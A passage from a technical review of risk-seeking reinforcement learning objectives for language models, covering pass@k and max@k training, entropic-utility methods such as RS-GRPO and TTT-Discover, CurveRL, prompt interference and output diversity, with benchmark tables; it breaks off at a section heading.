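None of these weights is negative. Zhang and colleagues consider this good for stability, because lowering a response's probability can make gradients very large. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues consider it a flaw, because if the weights in a group have a positive average, part of each update raises the probability of whatever the model happened to sample, which adds noise.

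The usual remedy, subtracting the average weight of the other responses, would bias the gradient here because each of those weights depends on a comparison with the response in question. Takashiro and colleagues therefore recompute the other weights with that response left out of the comparisons. A response's weight is then the average best reward in groups of k that contain it, minus the average best reward in groups of k that don't. These weights sum to zero in every batch. The method needs at least k + 1 samples.

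The table compares the three versions for n = 16 and k = 8, in multiples of k/n. All three have the same expected gradient.

| Version | 1 of 16 correct: weight if correct | Weight if incorrect | 4 of 16 correct: weight if correct | Weight if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group credit | 1 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Minus companions' result | 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Zero-mean | 1 | −0.07 | 0.08 | −0.03 |

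When training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the zero-mean weights reduced estimated gradient variance by 77% compared with Walder and Karkhanis's version. Average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.4% for Llama and 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Ordinary GRPO remained competitive when the model had only a few attempts.

### Advantage shaping as a change of objective

Some methods adjust GRPO's weights, called advantages, without deriving them from an objective. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) computes weights for groups of k and divides them by the standard deviation of the group reward. Takashiro and colleagues show that, before this division, the weights are proportional to those of their own method.

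However, the division changes the objective. Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove that, with many samples, the method maximizes (2/k) arcsin √(pass@k), which puts less emphasis on hard prompts than pass@k does. For k = 8, exact pass@k training gives a prompt with a 5% success rate 89 times the weight of one with a 50% success rate, while the normalized version gives it 12 times the weight.

By the same reasoning, a developer can maximize any increasing function h of the success rate p by multiplying GRPO's weights by h'(p)√(p(1 − p)). A developer can also start with the weights and work out which function they maximize. For example, multiplying GRPO's weights by 1 − p, a common way to emphasize hard prompts, maximizes arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p)). The second term is largest at p = 0.5, so Thrampoulidis and colleagues interpret it as a regularizer that keeps some probability on wrong answers, which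 may leave room to explore other solutions.

### Graded rewards and rank-dependent preferences

For graded rewards, let F(r) be the probability that a response from the current policy earns at most r. If ties are negligible, the earlier formula for best-of-N sampling implies

max@k = E[ r · k F(r)^(k−1) ].

The factor k F(r)^(k−1) depends only on a response's rank among the policy's outputs. For k = 8, it is 0.06 at the median, 3.8 at the 90th percentile and 7.5 at the 99th.

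Max@k transforms the probabilities and leaves the rewards unchanged, which makes it an example of the dual theory of choice that the economist Menahem Yaari proposed in 1987. Expected utility transforms the rewards instead, and no fixed u(r) can reproduce max@k. With rewards of 0 and 1, max@2 is 0 for a model that always fails, 0.75 for one that succeeds half the time and 1 for one that always succeeds. The average of any u(r) would put the middle model exactly halfway between the other two. CVaR also weights rewards by rank, but it puts all the weight on the lowest ranks.

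A rank-dependent preference doesn't change with the units of reward. The gamble between 0 and 2 has a max@2 of 1.5, and multiplying the rewards by ten gives 15. The same scaling raises the entropic objective with η = 1 from 1.43 to 19.3, almost the maximum of 20, so it becomes far more risk-seeking. Max@k still depends on the spacing between rewards, unlike methods that replace scores with ranks.

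The gradient must also account for the fact that making a response more likely changes the ranks of the others. Zhang and colleagues show that a response's gradient weight is k times the average amount by which its reward exceeds the highest reward among k − 1 other samples, counting zero when it doesn't. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a response with reward r has weight r^k. For k = 8, the weight is 0.43 for a reward of 0.9 and 0.004 for a reward of 0.5.

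In general, the slope of this weight in r is k F(r)^(k−1), as in the convex transform that Matrenok and colleagues derived for the optimal policy. Here F describes the current policy, so the transform changes as the policy improves. A reward that was exceptional early in training can become average later and then get almost no weight.

Walder and Karkhanis illustrate the effect on risk-taking with a policy that draws a number from a normal distribution with a fixed spread. The reward rises with the number up to 1 and is zero above it. As k increases, the best policy moves its mean closer to 1. More samples then exceed 1 and earn nothing, but a single sample just below 1 is enough for a high maximum.

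### Experiments on mathematics, code and puzzles

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B with 16 responses per prompt. They tested the models on mathematics problems, programming tasks and an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. The table gives percentages on held-out problems, averaged over three runs.

| Model and task | Pass@1, ordinary training | Pass@1, trained with k = 8 | Pass@16, ordinary training | Pass@16, trained with k = 8 |
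|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, mathematics | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama, mathematics | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma, code | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama, code | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemma, puzzles | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama, puzzles | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

On mathematics and code, training for pass@8 raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points and lowered pass@1 by 2 to 4. On the puzzles, where ordinary training had stalled, it raised both by a wide margin. Gemma solved only 12% of the training puzzles at least once during ordinary training, compared with 84% when trained with k = 8. A bonus for more random output, tuned separately for each task, helped much less.

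Small differences in these results are unreliable. For Llama on code, ordinary training gave a pass@1 of 67.38% and a pass@2 of 67.45%. Each additional attempt can raise the pass rate by no more than the previous one did, so pass@16 should be at most 68.4%, but the reported value is 72.8%. Sampling error of about one percentage point in each estimate could explain this inconsistency, which doesn't cast doubt on the larger effects.

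The reason for the large effect on the puzzles is less certain. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, point out that pass@k weights differ from GRPO's in three ways at once: they emphasize hard prompts, can remove the pressure against wrong answers, and change the overall size of the updates. When success rates are near zero, pass@8 weights make the expected gradient about eight times as large on every prompt. Some of the gain on the puzzles could therefore come from larger steps, depending on the optimizer.

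Zhang and colleagues tested RSPO on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and a 7B version, also with 16 responses per problem. On all five mathematics benchmarks, it beat the simple method that gives every response the group's reward. That method got worse as k rose from 2 to 4 to 8, as expected from hitchhiking. RSPO tended to do best when k was the same in training and evaluation. The pattern held on two benchmarks too new to have been in the models' original training data.

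Both papers found that k should be well below the number of samples. With k = 4, RSPO performed worst with four samples per problem and best with 32. Zhang and colleagues recommend using at least 2k samples. In Walder and Karkhanis's experiments, an earlier method that sets k to the total number of samples, 16, had a lower pass@16 than training with k = 8 on every task. When the number of samples equals k, there is only one group to average over, so the estimate is noisy.

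### Partial credit for code

Bagirov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on programming problems, where the fraction of tests passed is a natural graded reward. In ordinary GRPO training, this reward raised pass@1 on held-out CodeContests problems from 21% to 26%, while a reward only for passing every test lowered it to 9%. The stricter reward provides no training signal when none of the model's eight attempts at a problem passes every test.

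Bagirov and colleagues then trained for max@k, reusing each batch of samples for several updates. After the first update, the samples no longer come from the current policy. An exact correction multiplies the probability ratios of all k responses in each group, which takes too much computation. They instead use an approximation that is accurate when the policy has changed little. The table gives the average percentage of tests passed by one response and by the best of 128.

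| Training | CodeContests, one | CodeContests, best of 128 | LiveCodeBench, one | LiveCodeBench, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 71.0 | 26.6 | 59.8 |
| GRPO | 40.1 | 70.1 | 34.3 | 60.8 |
| Max@k, Walder and Karkhanis's weights | 38.5 | 64.7 | 33.3 | 53.0 |
| Max@k, standardized weights | 38.9 | 69.3 | 33.8 | 57.9 |
| Max@k, corrected for reused samples | 37.0 | 71.8 | 33.8 | 61.6 |

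Standardizing the weights within each group raised the best-of-128 score on all five benchmarks in the study. Because standardizing gives the weights a zero mean, this result supports Takashiro and colleagues' case for zero-mean weights, although dividing by the standard deviation may also have helped.

The corrected method had the highest best-of-128 score among the max@k methods on four of the five benchmarks. But it beat plain GRPO with the same number of updates by only 1.7 points on CodeContests and 0.8 on LiveCodeBench, and with a single response it was 3.1 points worse on CodeContests. Plain GRPO reached a best-of-128 score of 62.7 on LiveCodeBench after four passes through the data, compared with 61.6 for the corrected method after one pass. When rewards include partial credit, ordinary training may therefore provide most of the benefit of max@k training.

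### Prompt interference and the loss of single-response accuracy

For one prompt, the pass@k gradient is the ordinary gradient times a positive number, so a small step that raises pass@k also raises the success rate. Yet pass@1 fell in most of Walder and Karkhanis's comparisons, partly because pass@k training gives little weight to prompts that the model already solves fairly often. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, show that pass@k training can also actively lower pass@1, because all prompts share the same parameters.

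They give each prompt x an agreement score a(x), the inner product of its own success-rate gradient with the average gradient over all prompts. A negative score means that a small step to improve this prompt lowers the average success rate. With w(x) as the pass@k weight, the inner product of the full pass@k and pass@1 gradients is

E[ w(x) a(x) ] = E[w(x)] E[a(x)] + Cov(w(x), a(x)).

If this is negative, a small enough step along the pass@k gradient raises pass@k and lowers pass@1. The unweighted average of a(x) is never negative, because it equals the squared length of the pass@1 gradient. The two objectives therefore conflict only when some prompts have negative agreement and receive enough extra weight to outweigh the rest.

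Suppose 90% of prompts have a success rate of 0.5 and an agreement score of 1, while the other 10% have a success rate of 0.05 and a score of −2. The weighted average is 0.70 for k = 1 and 0.13 for k = 3, but turns negative at k = 4, where it is −0.24. Barakat and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists whenever the prompts with clearly negative agreement are all harder than the rest. If hard prompts agree with the average gradient, raising k creates no conflict.

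To check whether real models meet the condition, they measured gradients in the final layer of two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on mathematics problems. They kept only very easy and very hard problems. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama version, these were 464 problems with a success rate above 85% and 86 with a success rate below 10%. The hard problems tended to have negative agreement scores, and pass@k weighting changed the average score from positive to negative. Leaving out medium-difficulty problems makes a conflict easier to find, so the result shows that interference occurs but not how common it is in a normal training set.

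Barakat and colleagues provide more direct evidence from five independent full training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 on 2,000 problems and tested it on 500 others.

| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Cosine between the two gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | 0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

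Pass@1 fell below its starting value, so neglect of easy prompts cannot fully explain the decline. The gradients also began to conflict early, before most of the decline. A parallel run on ordinary rewards would show how much of the decline comes from the pass@8 objective rather than this training setup in general.

Barakat and colleagues recommend measuring the agreement of low-success prompts before raising k. They suggest capping the weights or training on both objectives at once as possible remedies.

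### Pass@k training on problems the model cannot solve

Pass@k training is most attractive for hard problems, but *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) found that it failed on very hard ones. Its experiments used mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had not solved in 128 attempts. As k was raised, the trained model solved fewer of these problems within eight attempts, and its average reward fell.

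As with log p, no weighting of the samples helps if none of them is correct. Qu and colleagues add that pass@k moves reward towards incorrect responses, which narrows the gap in reward between them and the rare correct ones. Whether the gap narrows depends on k and the estimator. With one correct response among eight samples, Walder and Karkhanis's group-credit weights make the gap 2.3 times as large as in ordinary training for k = 4, but remove it for k = 8.

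Even an exact gradient would not have helped much. When every problem has a success rate near zero, the weight k(1 − p)^(k−1) is close to k for all of them, so the objective does not shift effort from easier problems to harder ones. The puzzles in Walder and Karkhanis's experiment were probably a more favorable case, because successes were rare but frequent enough to learn from.

Qu and colleagues' own method makes success more likely by adding the opening of a human-written solution to some prompts, which the model then has to continue. What the model learns carries over to the same problems without the hint. Within 16 attempts, the model trained this way solved about 10% more of the hard problems than one trained the standard way.

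When easy problems were mixed into the hard set, progress on the hard problems leveled off below what training on them alone achieved, because ordinary training concentrated on problems where the model was already earning reward. Interference can therefore hurt hard problems under ordinary training, just as it can hurt easy ones under pass@k.

### Pass@k as an objective or a measurement

As a measurement, pass@k shows which problems a model can solve within k attempts. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) treats the problems that remain unsolved after k attempts as a practical sign of the model's limits. A developer can measure pass@k at a large k after training, whereas training for k = 256 without bias would need at least 256 responses to every prompt. High values need careful interpretation, since a guess with a 1% chance of being right succeeds at least once in 256 attempts 92%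 of the time.

The case for training on pass@k is strongest when a reliable checker will test every attempt, as with formal proofs. Training on an ordinary objective then puts effort into making the model more reliable on problems it can already solve, which the user doesn't need. Reinforcement learning can also lower a model's pass@k, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the models showing this drop were trained for k = 1 and tested at a much larger k, so the result may reflect the objective rather than a limit on what reinforcement learning can teach.

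Without a checker, the same insensitivity to reliability is a serious drawback. Pass@8 is almost as high for a model that is right half the time as for one that is always right, but a user who sees only one answer would notice the difference. Barakat and colleagues add that many products must answer quickly or cheaply, and need a dependable first response even when retries are possible. A developer who mainly wants more effort on hard prompts can use log p instead, which still gives weight to easy ones.

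A developer can change k during training. Walder and Karkhanis trained one model with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then with k = 1. It ended with a higher pass@k than ordinary training produced at every k above 1 they measured, with no loss in pass@1. Decugis and colleagues trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on programming problems and likewise found that emphasizing hard problems helps most while the model is still exploring, and emphasizing medium ones helps later. Their method adjusts this weighting automatically, based on the model's recent success rates and the randomness of its output. With it, the 7-billion-parameter model reached its best pass@1 score 20,000 steps earlier than with the best fixed weighting.

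## Exponential utility in language-model training

A developer who trains for pass@k has to pick k in advance, and the training signal nearly vanishes on prompts that the model often solves. The entropic objective, (1/η) log E[exp(ηr)], replaces k with a continuous parameter, η, and always gives easy prompts some weight. Two methods apply it to language models. RS-GRPO, which Jiang and colleagues published in September 2025, trains a model on many mathematics problems so that it can solve new ones. TTT-Discover, from January 2026, trains a model on one open problem and keeps only the best solution.

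### How RS-GRPO weights responses

RS-GRPO changes one step of GRPO, the calculation of each response's weight. For a group of responses to the same prompt, the weight of response i is

A_i = (1/η) ( exp(ηr_i) / M − 1 ), where M is the group's average of exp(ηr).

This is the entropic gradient derived earlier, with a sample average in place of the true expectation. Jiang and colleagues also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

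With right-or-wrong rewards, this equals the ordinary weight (reward minus group mean) times the prompt weight given earlier for the entropic objective,

c(p) = (e^η − 1) / (η(1 + p(e^η − 1))),

where p is the fraction of the group that is correct. At η = 2, c(p) passes 1 at p = 0.34. It stays between 3.19, for prompts that the model almost never solves, and 0.43, for prompts that it almost always solves. The ratio of these two limits is e^η.

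A larger η does not always put more weight on hard prompts, as the values of c(p) for groups of 16 show:

| η | 1 of 16 correct | 8 of 16 correct | 15 of 16 correct | Hardest relative to easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 3.08 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 11.8 |
| 8 | 1.99 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 14.9 |

For large η, c(p) is close to 1/(ηp), which is the weight 1/p that comes from log p, divided by η. The relative emphasis therefore levels off at 15 for these groups, while all the weights keep shrinking. Raising η beyond 4 mostly lowers the effective learning rate.

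### When a large η helps the best response

In the earlier test with 100 options, ordinary training settled on a reward of 0.6, while η of 4 or more reached the best reward of 1.0. Jiang and colleagues prove three results about a single gradient step that help explain this. If some option's reward lies between the best and the worst, an ordinary step from some policies makes the best option less likely. A large enough η makes the best option more likely from any policy. Past a certain point, raising η makes that improvement smaller.

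A smaller example shows all three effects. Suppose three options have rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the policy chooses them 1%, 90% and 9% of the time. The average reward is 0.55, so the middle option is slightly better than average, and it gains the most from an ordinary step because it is chosen so often. The table gives the effect of one exact step with a learning rate of 1.

| η | Relative change in the best option's probability |
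|---|---|
| near 0 | −3.1% |
| 2 | −1.2% |
| 4 | +0.3% |
| 16 | +10.2% |
| 30 | +6.2% |
| 100 | +1.8% |

The proof also gives a value of η that is always sufficient, (1/Δ) log(1/π₁), where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards and π₁ is the probability of the best option. In the example this value is 11.5, although η = 4 is enough. The required η grows as the best option becomes less probable or the gap shrinks.

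These results assume exact gradients, to which every option contributes. Training on samples is less favorable, because a response with a 1% probability is missing from 85% of groups of 16 samples.

The example also has little relevance to mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, where no response earns an intermediate reward. On such problems, η only shifts effort between prompts, as shown earlier.

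### Results on mathematics

Jiang and colleagues trained five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. The table shows average percentages for two of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained on the DeepMath dataset. The three comparison methods all use k = 4.

| Training | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@32 | 1.5B, pass@1 | 1.5B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
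| None | 4.9 | 28.7 | 6.7 | 30.5 |
| GRPO | 26.6 | 45.3 | 21.4 | 37.5 |
| RS-GRPO, η = 2 | 28.6 | 48.3 | 21.3 | 42.0 |
| Pass@k, centered weights | 26.2 | 51.0 | 20.4 | 42.3 |
| Pass@k, normalized weights | 26.3 | 49.8 | 20.9 | 41.2 |
| Pass@k, no negative weights | – | – | 16.7 | 36.6 |

RS-GRPO improved on GRPO at both pass@1 and pass@32 for the 7B model, and at pass@32 for the 1.5B model. On the 7B model, pass@4 training with centered weights scored 2.7 points higher than RS-GRPO at pass@32 but 2.4 points lower at pass@1. This trade-off is consistent with how the methods weight prompts, since pass@4 training gives almost no weight to prompts that the model usually solves, while RS-GRPO still trains for reliable single answers. The comparison covers only one value of k and one of η, so a pass@k method with a smaller k might give a balance similar to RS-GRPO's.

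With many attempts per problem, RS-GRPO outperformed the untrained model in some cases but not others. At k above 256, GRPO fell below the untrained model for both Qwen2.5-Math models and Qwen3-4B, while RS-GRPO stayed above it. But for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RS-GRPO also failed to beat the untrained model at high k. Llama's pass@32 on the MATH500 benchmark was 89.6% before training, 78.4% after GRPO and 83.8% after RS-GRPO. Jiang and colleagues suspect that training got stuck in a local optimum because the best policy was too far from these models' starting points.

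They also compared η = 0, 2, 4 and 8. With higher η, the models solved more of the training problems at least once, but their average training reward rose more slowly, as one would expect from the shrinking weights. They recommend η = 2. Pass@1 did not improve on that setting when they lowered η during training, switched to the ordinary objective partway through, or used a larger η on harder prompts.

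Yu and colleagues had more success varying η within a response. They work with diffusion language models, which start from a block of masked tokens and reveal several at a time. Their method uses the highest η when the block is fully masked and lowers it towards half that value as the model reveals tokens. Early choices, which determine the most about the answer, therefore get the most risk-seeking weights.

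On two diffusion models and four mathematics benchmarks, the method beat GRPO on pass@k for every k from 1 to 64. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 was 9.6%, compared with 3.9% under GRPO. The 4-billion-parameter model's gain over GRPO on the same benchmark was 1.2 points at pass@1 and 8.9 at pass@64. The advantage persisted when Yu and colleagues rescaled the weights to the same overall size as GRPO's, so larger updates do not explain it. They chose the checkpoints and values of η using these same benchmarks, for the baselines as well as their own method, which probably inflates all the scores somewhat.

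### The dispute over all-positive weights

Walder and Karkhanis's pass@k method, in the last row of the earlier table, did worse than GRPO on both measures. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to its weights, which are never negative. They argue that when training never penalizes wrong answers, the model's output quickly becomes less random and the model stops finding new solutions.

All-positive weights can have exactly the same expected gradient as centered ones and differ only in noise, which answers this criticism. Jiang and colleagues also start with weights that are positive for every response, then subtract the constant 1/η.

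The results support this reading. The competing method with centered weights also optimizes pass@4, but it gives wrong answers negative weights. On the 1.5B model, it scored 3.7 points higher at pass@1 and 5.7 points higher at pass@32 than the version without negative weights. The problem therefore seems to be the estimator, not pass@k as a goal. The two formulas also differ in overall scale by a factor of k, which could account for part of the gap, depending on the optimizer.

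Noise can still ruin a training run, so the criticism matters in practice. But Walder and Karkhanis obtained large gains in pass@16 without negative weights in the experiments described earlier, so the problem does not always occur. A developer who wants to avoid it can use the zero-mean weights that Takashiro and colleagues later derived for the same objective.

### Training on one problem

TTT-Discover applies the entropic objective to a search for a single record-breaking solution. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, separately on each problem. The rewards were graded, such as the inverse of a program's running time.

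A run has 50 steps and costs about $500. In each step, the method selects eight starting points from a store of earlier solutions, and the model writes 64 attempts to improve on each. An automatic checker scores the 512 attempts, the training algorithm updates the model, and the best new solutions go into the store. The selection rule favors starting points that have led to the highest single reward, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. At the end, the method returns the best solution from any step.

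For each starting point, the objective is log E[exp(ηr)], without the factor 1/η. The weight of a response is then exp(ηr)/M − 1, where M is again the average of exp(ηr). The implementation leaves the response being weighted out of that average.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found it hard to choose one η for a whole run. Early on, a few attempts may have much higher rewards than the rest, and a large η lets them dominate the update. Later, the attempts have nearly equal rewards, and a small η gives them all a weight close to zero.

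Their solution is to set η afresh for each group. Let q be the distribution that gives each of the N sampled responses a probability proportional to exp(ηr). The method increases η until

KL(q ‖ uniform) = ln 2.

This divergence equals ln N minus the entropy of q. At the limit, q therefore has the same entropy as an even split over half the group, or 32 of the 64 attempts.

If the rewards are roughly normal with standard deviation s, the divergence is η²s²/2, so the limit gives η ≈ 1.18/s. A response's weight then depends only on how many standard deviations it lies above the group's mean:

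| Standard deviations above the mean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight with adaptive η | −0.5 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 16 |
| Weight with η = 2, s = 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Unlike a fixed η, the adaptive rule gives the same weights if every reward in the group is multiplied by ten. Leaving out the factor 1/η matters here because, at s = 0.01, including that factor would divide the adaptive weights by 118.

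Part of the rule's effect is rescaling, which GRPO achieves by dividing by the standard deviation. The risk-seeking part is the curve in the first row of the table, where a response three standard deviations above the mean gets 26 times the weight of a response one standard deviation above it. After GRPO's division, the ratio would be 3.

The rule does not work well for binary (right-or-wrong) rewards. If a fraction p of the group is correct, the divergence cannot exceed ln(1/p), so no η can raise it to ln 2 when more than half of the attempts succeed. Yuksekgonul and colleagues restrict the method to continuous rewards and leave sparse and binary rewards to future work.

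### The GPU-kernel ablation

The main test of the objective used a competition to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor, for an operation from the protein-folding model AlphaFold. Every version below could make 25,600 attempts.

| Training | Starting points | Best runtime (μs) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adaptive η | store, full selection rule | 1203 |
| Entropic, η = 2 | store, full selection rule | 1484 |
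| Expected reward | store, full selection rule | 1986 |
| None | store, full selection rule | 2061 |
| Entropic, adaptive η | store, simpler rule | 1329 |
| Entropic, adaptive η | always from scratch | 5274 |
| Expected reward | always from scratch | 5329 |
| None | always from scratch | 5352 |

The best human kernel took 1371 μs, and only the two versions that combined adaptive η with reuse of earlier solutions beat it. With the full selection rule, training on expected reward cut the runtime by 4% compared with no training, and adaptive η cut it by 42%. The store of earlier solutions made the largest difference, reducing the runtime from 5352 to 2061 μs without any training. Adaptive η helped very little without the store, probably because a good attempt then influences later ones only through the model's parameters, and 50 updates are too few for that.

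Each runtime is the best result of one run, which a single lucky attempt can change, so the smaller gaps may not be reliable. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also say that more tuning, such as a task-specific schedule for η, might improve the weaker versions.

Results on other problems were mostly strong. TTT-Discover set new records on Erdős' minimum overlap problem in combinatorics and on one of two autocorrelation inequalities, and its programs would have won two past programming contests. It set no record on the other inequality, only matched the best known circle packings, and did not significantly beat the best human entry on a second kernel task. Training was not always necessary for a record. On the overlap problem, where lower is better, 25,600 attempts from the untrained model improved the best known bound from 0.380924 to 0.380906, and TTT-Discover reached 0.380876.

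### Who uses the other attempts

Risk seeking suits TTT-Discover because people use only the best of its 25,600 attempts. A bad attempt wastes only the computing time needed to generate and score it, and a good average has no value in itself. The developer can identify the best solution from the checker's scores without guessing, provided that the scores measure what people want. The developer discards the trained model after the run, so its reliability on other problems doesn't matter, and there are no other prompts for training to neglect or interfere with.

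These justifications don't apply to RS-GRPO, because its model goes on to answer new questions, often for users who see a single answer and cannot check it. RS-GRPO's results on single answers are mixed. Pass@1 rose by 2 points on the 7B model and stayed level on the 1.5B model. Jiang and colleagues also compared results on individual problems for the 7B model. They found that 8% of problems went from never solved under GRPO to solved up to 40% of the time under RS-GRPO, while 3% moved the other way. But 3% went from always solved to solved only 60% to 100% of the time, while 1% moved the other way.

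The better argument for RS-GRPO is that extra effort on hard problems can be a good way to reach high average accuracy. This argument does not depend on valuing a spread of outcomes, and pass@1 is the right measure for testing it.

Even for discovery, the entropic objective only approximates the goal, because it reinforces the attempts that score best now, while the final result may depend on an approach that still scores poorly. Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, trained five small sets of adjustments to one model and added a bonus for attempts on which the five disagreed. The bonus grows with the adaptive η, since a high η means the attempts have become nearly equal in reward. In runs with only 64 attempts per round, the bonus raised the best reward on three of four mathematics tasks.

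Riaz and colleagues attribute the narrowing of the search to training for expected reward. But their baseline, TTT-Discover, already uses the entropic objective, so risk-seeking weights evidently do not prevent the narrowing. *CURIO* (2026) similarly warns that updates which strongly favor high rewards can concentrate the policy on its current successes, and adds a learned curiosity signal.

Other follow-ups question how much training a single problem needs. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found that, on programming tasks with frequent, graded feedback, test-time training with plain GRPO worked best after one or two steps. It used a budget of 320 attempts and did not test the entropic objective. The paper says that TTT-Discover lacks a comparison with best-of-N at equal compute, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues report one for most of their tasks. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) reduces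 the cost by training only an 8-billion-parameter model that proposes strategies, while another model writes the solutions. A run cost about $120, versus $283 for TTT-Discover in the same setting.

### CurveRL and the choice of utility

RS-GRPO and TTT-Discover use the same family of objectives for different purposes. This fits Sun and colleagues' argument in *CurveRL* that no utility is best for all training, because the choice reflects what the designer wants. They argue that a designer who cares most about hard problems should choose a different utility from one who cares about average performance. They also note that decades of research on risk-sensitive control have not produced an agreed risk measure.

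They also deny that maximum likelihood makes log p, MaxRL's objective, the natural choice. The classical guarantees for maximum likelihood apply to estimating a fixed population from data. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own data, which change as it learns, so there is no fixed population to estimate.

Sun and colleagues do think that weights based only on a prompt's own success rate can be improved. Early in training, most success rates are close to 0, and such weights hardly distinguish a prompt that the model is about to master from a hopeless one. Their method, CurveRL, replaces the success rate with its rank. Let F(p) be the fraction of recent prompts with a success rate of at most p, and f(p) the density of prompts at p. The method maximizes the average of log F(p), which gives each prompt the weight

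f(p)/F(p).

The denominator gives more weight to prompts that are hard relative to the others, and the numerator gives more weight to prompts whose success rates are currently common. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, F(p) would equal p and the weight would be 1/p, as in MaxRL.

CurveRL estimates F from the previous ten batches and treats it as fixed during each update. This lag is essential because if F always described the current policy, the ranks would be spread evenly whatever the policy did, and every policy would get the same score. The objective therefore changes during training as F is re-estimated.

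Sun and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem. The table gives average percentages on five benchmarks.

| Training | 1.7B, pass@1 | 1.7B, pass@64 | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 33.8 | 16.5 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 16.1 | 32.6 | 25.1 | 43.7 |
| MaxRL | 16.9 | 37.7 | 26.4 | 48.7 |
| CurveRL | 17.1 | 39.9 | 26.7 | 53.4 |

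CurveRL's lead over MaxRL is clear at pass@64 but only 0.2 to 0.3 points at pass@1. Both methods have higher average pass@1 and pass@64 than GRPO, so a designer would prefer either to GRPO here, whether they cared only about single answers or only about many attempts. The designer's priorities matter when one method has the better pass@1 and another the better pass@64, as with RS-GRPO and the competing pass@k method.

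## What risk aversion and risk seeking do to output diversity

Reward training usually makes a model better at solving a problem on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the untrained model often does better. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the untrained models overtook them as the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level quantitative problems, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

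Lucky guesses probably explain little of this reversal. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems the models could solve. The untrained model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The reversal also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

They concluded that this kind of training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach, without adding new ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes this. It followed individual problems through training and found that some became solvable within 256 attempts for the first time, while a growing number of others no longer were. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and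 pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, so the decline is avoidable. However, its method gives the model a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit, so some of the new solutions may come from the teacher.

### Right-or-wrong rewards and the flat optimum

Right-or-wrong rewards don't protect variety among correct answers, because every policy that is always correct gets the same score. Dymetman describes this optimum as flat. Risk-seeking objectives don't change this, because pass@k, log p and the entropic objective all depend only on a policy's success rate on each prompt. A model that always repeats one correct solution therefore gets a perfect score on all of them.

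A KL penalty breaks the tie. As its weight τ goes to 0, the optimal policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy with its incorrect responses removed. But a real model may not be able to represent the filtered model, and a small τ then favors a higher success rate over variety. In one of his examples, three of five responses are correct, and the filtered model gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One candidate policy keeps these proportions but fails 7% of the time. Another fails 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single response. When τ is below about 0.06, the objective ranks the second policy higher.

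Dymetman suggests minimizing the KL divergence in the other direction, from the filtered model to the policy, which heavily penalizes a policy for dropping a correct solution. Accuracy suffers when the model's capacity is limited. In his three-digit example, the restricted policy that minimized this divergence was correct only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the reference policy.

The flat optimum alone cannot explain the fall in pass@k. Losing variety among correct answers to a prompt does not lower pass@k on that prompt if the model reliably produces the remaining correct answer. Average pass@k falls only if the success rate falls on some prompts.

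### Strategies that several prompts share

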